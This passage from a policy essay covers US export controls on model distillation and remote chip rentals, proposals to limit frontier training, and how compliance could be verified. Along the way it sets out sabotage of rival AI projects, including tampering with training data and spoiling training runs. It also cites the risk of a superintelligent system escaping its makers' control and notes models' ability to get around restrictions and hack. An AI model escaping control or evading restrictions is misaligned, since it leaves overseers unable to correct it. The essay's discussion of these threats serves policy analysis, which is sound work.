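The government has mostly responded with accusations and investigations. Daily AI Bites' *Model Distillation Wars* (2026) describes a memorandum of 23 April in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that by July the administration was distinguishing small or authorised distillation, which it accepted as normal, from large campaigns using fraudulent accounts, which it called theft. BIS has opened a formal investigation of Chinese firms including Moonshot, which Kratsios also suspected of evading chip controls.

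Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. Companies have done more in practice to prevent distillation, by closing accounts and making their models' reasoning harder to collect.

This restraint is partly a matter of law. Anthropic can enforce its terms of service against a customer, but export controls are poorly suited to distillation. If one answer from a model is not an export, neither are 16 million, but if every answer is an export, BIS would have to license an enormous amount of ordinary conversation. Whether a customer is stealing or following normal practice also depends on permission and scale, not on what the two parties exchange, so officials cannot tell from a single exchange.

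The security concern has some basis. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies Chinese-language research, found that Chinese institutions already use, or propose to use, distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. They might be able to do much of this with openly published models too.

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2022 American rules have increasingly stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. Many rented them instead, from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS (2026) says that its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using remote computing like this to get around existing restrictions. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing the rule.

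A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to Chinese customers. The rule also covers customers from 21 other countries under American arms embargoes and from Macau, including customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. BIS will consider applications case by case. Data centres that share work count as one. If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers' owners, the seller is presumed to know about a violation. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them.

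BIS had advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The new rule still applies because it restricts the chips, which were exported at some point. If a data centre later starts using them for a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer inside the country. National Law Review (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can therefore need new authorisation, although they have not moved.

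This legal argument is better than the one for the June order, because it at least involves a physical American product whose sale BIS has always been able to restrict. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". But WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a new power, and the bill has not become law. The rule also requires data centres that already serve such customers to obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027, according to VOA), but does not identify the prohibition from which the licence would exempt them.

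BIS also says that an October 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. If that reading is upheld, many data centres have been breaking the law for years. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and that companies had reason to think the practice lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

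The rule also covers only foreign data centres, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Texas. The company would get the same computing power, though officials may find domestic servers easier to monitor.

### What the threshold allows

A chip's processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing performance of 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to pass a combined 12 million. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system, with 72 chips each, also pass that total.

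The limit is easier to judge in terms of training. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips never work at their peak for long, and 40 per cent is a reasonable efficiency for a large training run:

- 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second
- 3 × 10¹⁷ × 31.5 million seconds = a little over 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both the American and the Chinese rules on weights, would therefore take more than ten years. A run the size of K3's, roughly 10²⁵ operations, would take about a year, and by then the model would be well behind the frontier. A run the size of Kimi K2's, about 3 × 10²⁴, would take four months. A company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, but BIS might count them as linked if the company combined their chips for one training run.

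Running a finished model takes much less computing than building one. K3 needs about twenty 80-gigabyte chips, so a cluster at the threshold could hold 37 copies of it and serve many users. A Chinese bank or ministry can run a frontier-class open model on rented chips without coming near the threshold. The rule therefore limits building models far more than using them. But it applies whatever the computing is for, so a Chinese company that serves millions of foreign customers from a large data centre in Singapore could also need a licence.

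The effect will differ between companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed person, that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. That is the worst case, since BIS may grant some licences and rentals below the threshold remain unrestricted. According to VOA, Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had already missed its expected November release, and a source thought the rule might push it into 2027.

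Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips abroad. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, which remain in short supply. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the rule will have delayed Chinese developers and given them a stronger reason to stop renting American hardware.

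BIS has also tightened control over shipments of the chips themselves. Under the same rule, sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American headquarters or parents. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. These requirements are meant to stop smuggling, which is a transfer in the ordinary sense.

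### Keeping custody

The nearest nuclear parallel to access is an American bomb stored on an ally's air base but kept in American custody. The ally never uses the bomb in peacetime, whereas a model's customers use the model all day and keep something from each use. The table shows what customers still have if the owner withdraws access.

| Arrangement | What the owner can stop | What the other party keeps |
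|---|---|---|
| American bomb on an allied base, in peacetime | Any use of the bomb | Training in how to deliver it |
| Hosted model | All further use | Answers already received |
| Hosted model that a customer is distilling | Further questions | A model trained on the answers |
| Rented chips | Further computing | Any model already trained on them |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | The whole model |

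Rented chips therefore carry a larger long-term risk than the word "access" suggests. If a data centre cuts off Moonshot tomorrow, Moonshot still has every model it trained there. An ordinary customer of a hosted model, by contrast, keeps almost nothing when access is withdrawn. In June, within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic removed a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. No government could have had Kimi K3 withdrawn in this way after its release.

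The speed of the cut-off also alarmed customers. Allied countries lost a tool they had been using for their own cyber defence, with no warning and no say in the decision. Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users worldwide. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its new model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". De Gaulle reasoned similarly about American missiles in 1963. A government that often withdraws access gives its allies reason to want copies it can't withdraw. By the end of July, they could download one such model, K3.

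## Proposals to limit building as well as sharing

The American and Chinese export rules let a company train the largest model it can afford. Several proposals since 2024 would limit training as well. They differ mainly in whether they would limit everyone's training, only that of American companies, or only that of countries outside an approved group.

### Sabotage for rivals, denial for terrorists

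*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating strong and weak actors differently. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

They think the most dangerous step would be to let AI do AI research without people. Suppose a company had an AI researcher that worked 100 times as fast as a person, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Rival states would have reason to fear that the first state to do this might dominate every other state, or might lose control of what it had built.

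Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and think this prospect can deter states from starting one. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying, and might then bribe an insider to tamper with the training data or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the building. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out spies.

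"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already deters the AI superpowers from seeking dominance through AI, and that governments should make this deterrence more stable. It recommends that they tell each other how they would respond at each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to prevent attacks on data centres that only run chatbots.

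Threats may not deter terrorists or small pariah states, so the plan is to deny them the capability instead. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Companies would guard their weights and research ideas, and would block dangerous uses of the models they host. Countries would agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan does not try to keep these secrets from China, because they think security that strong would take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They worry more about public release than about Chinese theft, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. Countries such as Brazil, which are neither superpowers nor pariahs, would have to buy licensed chips and hope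 that the superpowers deter each other.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Three analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under the AI version a state would strike first to stop a rival from finishing its system. That is closer to preventive war, and the rival might well retaliate.

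The nuclear precedents are not very encouraging. The plan compares covert sabotage to the Stuxnet attack on Iran, but Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade, which suggests that sabotage may delay a determined government without deterring it. American officials also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in a 2025 essay for the magazine *AI Frontiers* that a rival may not be able to tell when a project is becoming dangerous. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a new idea that makes training much more efficient. A government might therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

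Hendrycks and his co-authors partly answer this by arguing that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that at most of them one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough. But their plan calls for companies to become secure enough to keep out terrorists, and it also depends on rival superpowers still being able to spy on them. Some level of security may meet both conditions, but a company could not easily tell whether it had reached it.

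They also object to a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would all stop once a model passed some danger threshold. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each power would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

### A cap on training for every party

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, tried to address the verification problem with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would put the same limits on all its members.

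The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model beyond 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring. These limits are low compared with past training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the 10²⁴ cap. Kimi K3's main run was probably about ten times the cap.

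Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would affect few private individuals. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the main cap. It could, however, pass the 10²² threshold in under three weeks.

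The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This is its most intrusive part, because it restricts what scientists may study, not just what companies may run. But the cap would not work for long without the ban, because if researchers kept finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, someone would eventually build a dangerous model within the limit.

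The draft is much more lenient about existing models, which people could continue to use and even train further, up to the 10²³ limit. For a model with K3's 104 billion active weights, that allows training on about 160 billion tokens, far more than is needed to remove its refusals. The chip threshold is also based on computing power, not memory. Sixteen H100s cannot hold K3, but a dozen H200s can, and because the two chips are equally fast, the dozen would escape monitoring. MIRI accepts these gaps because it is mainly trying to stop the next generation of models, but the treaty would do little about the misuse of current ones.

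Members could take "protective actions" against anyone who seemed about to build superintelligence, including states outside the treaty. The draft therefore keeps something like the threat of sabotage to enforce the cap. The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

The limits would be the same for every member, but American and Chinese companies would keep the best existing models. The treaty India wanted in the 1960s would similarly have frozen nuclear arsenals.

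### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would apply similar ideas in American law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar that included AI matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

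The bill would also pause the development of less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy one that was not already released.

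K3 may be just above or just below that line. If it is above, an American hospital that had downloaded K3 could not adapt it to medical records during the pause. The pause would thus restrict what recipients do with someone else's weights as well as what the large laboratories build.

Another proposed ban could affect recipients even more. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Two of these are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to the sponsors' press release, today's models can do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories already develop.

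Reason opposes the bill, but this objection is strong. The sponsors presented the ban as a measure against future superintelligence, with only a temporary pause for current systems, yet the list of traits appears to ban some current systems outright. The word "possess" could also criminalize anyone who downloaded a capable open-weight model before the law existed, unless the final text exempted them.

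People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". Because the bill cannot bind foreign developers, it would set a US policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

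Neither chamber has passed the bill. Democrats will control both from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but President Trump has resisted much weaker rules. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it. The current bill uses that term once without defining it, so the narrower bill would still need a definition, and its only ban would depend on it.

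### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow the building of frontier models without stopping it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. His outline of 30 November would extend that power to risky training. This is a large change because a company can do a lot with a model it never releases, including using it to build the next one.

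Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. They might then have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

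He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His plan is to slow companies at home and deny China the means to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China, though tightening those restrictions may make one harder to reach.

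Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, supports most of the outline. But thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant country. The answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause is about China. If he would still oppose one, he is relying on his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. thezvi finds little argument for the safety claim and doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that set out to game them.

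Amodei also has a commercial interest. A chip embargo hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a company that leads the field may lose less from a speed limit than one trying to catch up. But the waiting period would slow Anthropic's research first, and his outline does not include protection from lawsuits or a general ban on state AI laws. His interests are a good reason to read the details closely, but they don't justify dismissing the plan.

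### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Several writers have proposed a treaty closer to the nuclear one. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement backed by an International AI Agency. Each country would regulate its own largest training runs, and the agency would certify that the country's rules met a common standard. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) similarly asks leading states to regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting the rules.

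Under these plans, any country can in principle qualify for chips by adopting the rules, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states by a fixed date. But the countries that make the chips would have far more influence than the others, because a country that objected to the rules would have nowhere else to buy chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

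The privileged group would be even smaller if governments adopted another of Belfield's ideas, a joint project in which the United States and its allies carry out the frontier training runs. In return, the international agency would promote research, access to AI and wider sharing of its benefits. This resembles the nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology, but the proposal has no equivalent of Article VI, because the leading states would not promise to give up their lead.

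China objects to arrangements of this kind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". China has an obvious interest in making this objection, and it has drafted its own export controls. The objection still has force for countries that have neither chip factories nor frontier laboratories. Under such an arrangement, they would accept inspection in exchange for chips and a share of the benefits, but a promise to share benefits is hard to enforce. India complained that the nuclear treaty restrained newcomers more than established powers. The same complaint would apply here unless the leading states accepted limits on their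 own training.

The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Limit on building | Limit on sharing | Whom it would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rivals sabotage a bid for dominance | No chips, research secrets or dangerous weights for terrorists and pariah states | Superpowers through threats, weaker actors through denial |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No run above 10²⁴ operations | Existing models stay in use | All parties equally, and outsiders by force if necessary |
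| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence, and a pause at 10²⁵ operations and above | No possession or deployment of systems with "precursor" traits | Everyone under American law |
| Amodei's outline | Tests, waiting periods and a government power to block | Export controls on China and protection of weights | American frontier developers, and China through denial |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Certified national rules for large runs | No advanced chips for uncertified states | Every country that needs to import chips |

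### Toner's case against denial

Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in an April 2025 essay that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to the misuse of AI. The first company to reach a given capability spends a huge amount on it, but better chips and methods make the same capability cheaper every year until a great many people can afford it. Denying access can therefore only delay the spread. Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare, for instance by strengthening cyber defences and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

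How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast costs fall. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei estimated that they fall roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI's researchers had estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year, though their range was wide, from five to fourteen months.

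If the computing needed falls by a factor of *k* each year, the time it takes to fall from *A* operations to *B* is log(*A*/*B*) divided by log *k*. Take a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today, about as many as K3:

- At a threefold annual fall, the same capability would fit under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ after 2.1 years. At fourfold, it would take 1.7 years.
- Sixteen H100s, which can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, could train it after 3.6 years at threefold, or 2.8 years at fourfold.

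On these figures, a fixed limit becomes obsolete within a few years. MIRI would address this by banning research that makes training more efficient. The American bill would let an official change the threshold every year. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would begin with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a test of revenue or spending, and later move to tests of capability.

Newer research suggests that costs may fall more slowly for small groups. In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined Epoch AI's estimate that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and other published results, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, above all the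 switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A group with sixteen chips therefore gains less from these methods than a company with 30,000, and the calculation above may put the date when a small group could train its own K3 too early.

But small groups rarely need to train their own models, because they can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. The length of Toner's buffer now depends mostly on when a developer chooses to release a model's weights, and much less on what it would cost someone else to train a similar model.

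That partly supports Toner, because the time available for defence is short, and partly supports her opponents, because governments could lengthen it by delaying publication. The two approaches also complement each other if a government that delays a dangerous model's release for a year uses the extra time to repair software.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that defence may not catch up in time, because they think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A software company can send out a fix in days, but a water utility may run the same control system for decades, and vaccines take months to make and distribute even when a design is ready. This is a good reason to withhold some capabilities for as long as possible, but it doesn't show that anyone can withhold them permanently.

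Toner's argument is also about misuse, whereas MIRI mainly fears that a superintelligent system would escape its makers' control. If the first such system escaped, the harm would come before anyone had reproduced it more cheaply, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. Her argument is therefore much stronger against efforts to deny existing capabilities to weak actors than against limits on what the leading laboratories build next.

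### Checking a training run and checking a copy

A ban on large training runs is easier to verify than a ban on copying, because training needs a lot of equipment for a long time. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which might be possible by 2030, would be too large for any government to hide from satellites. Belfield estimates that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

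The runs that MIRI wants to ban can be far smaller. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 300 H100s for three months. With cooling, the chips would draw less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket. Hendrycks and his co-authors say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is true of giant ones, but satellites can't easily detect a few racks in an ordinary warehouse, so enforcing a low cap depends on knowing where the chips are.

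Inspectors could start with the few factories that make advanced chips, give each chip an identity number and record every sale. They could then visit data centres at random and leave tamper-evident cameras there. A chip can also measure how long signals take to reach it from several known places to work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show that it has left the country. It could also stop working unless its maker regularly renewed a digital permit. These methods are weakest for chips already sold, since nobody kept such a register for them and smugglers have moved some.

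Inspectors who find the chips must still work out how they are being used, because the same machines can train a banned model or answer customers' questions. One proposal that Belfield describes would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor would learn only that it was in use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could one day read the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. They call this speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector.

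Copying a model leaves much less evidence. K3's weights fit on a portable drive, and copying them uses no more power than any other file transfer. The original stays in place, so counting the owner's files would not reveal a theft. A company that monitors its network may notice a large transfer leaving it, but an employee can avoid the network by copying the weights to a drive.

An open release is easy to detect because the developer wants people to know about it. A government can enforce a ban on publication against a company in its own territory, but it can't find everyone who downloaded the model before the ban. Searching for people who possess a banned model would mean inspecting private computers. Controlling chips helps somewhat with the largest models, since a copy is useless without enough memory to run it, but this becomes ineffective as models of the same ability shrink to fit on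 a laptop.

The rules on research and internal use are harder to check from outside than those on training or publication. Amodei relies on evaluators who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They could see whether a new model was already helping to design its successor, which satellites and chip registers would not reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, but thezvi reports that neither has yet given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect its intellectual property.
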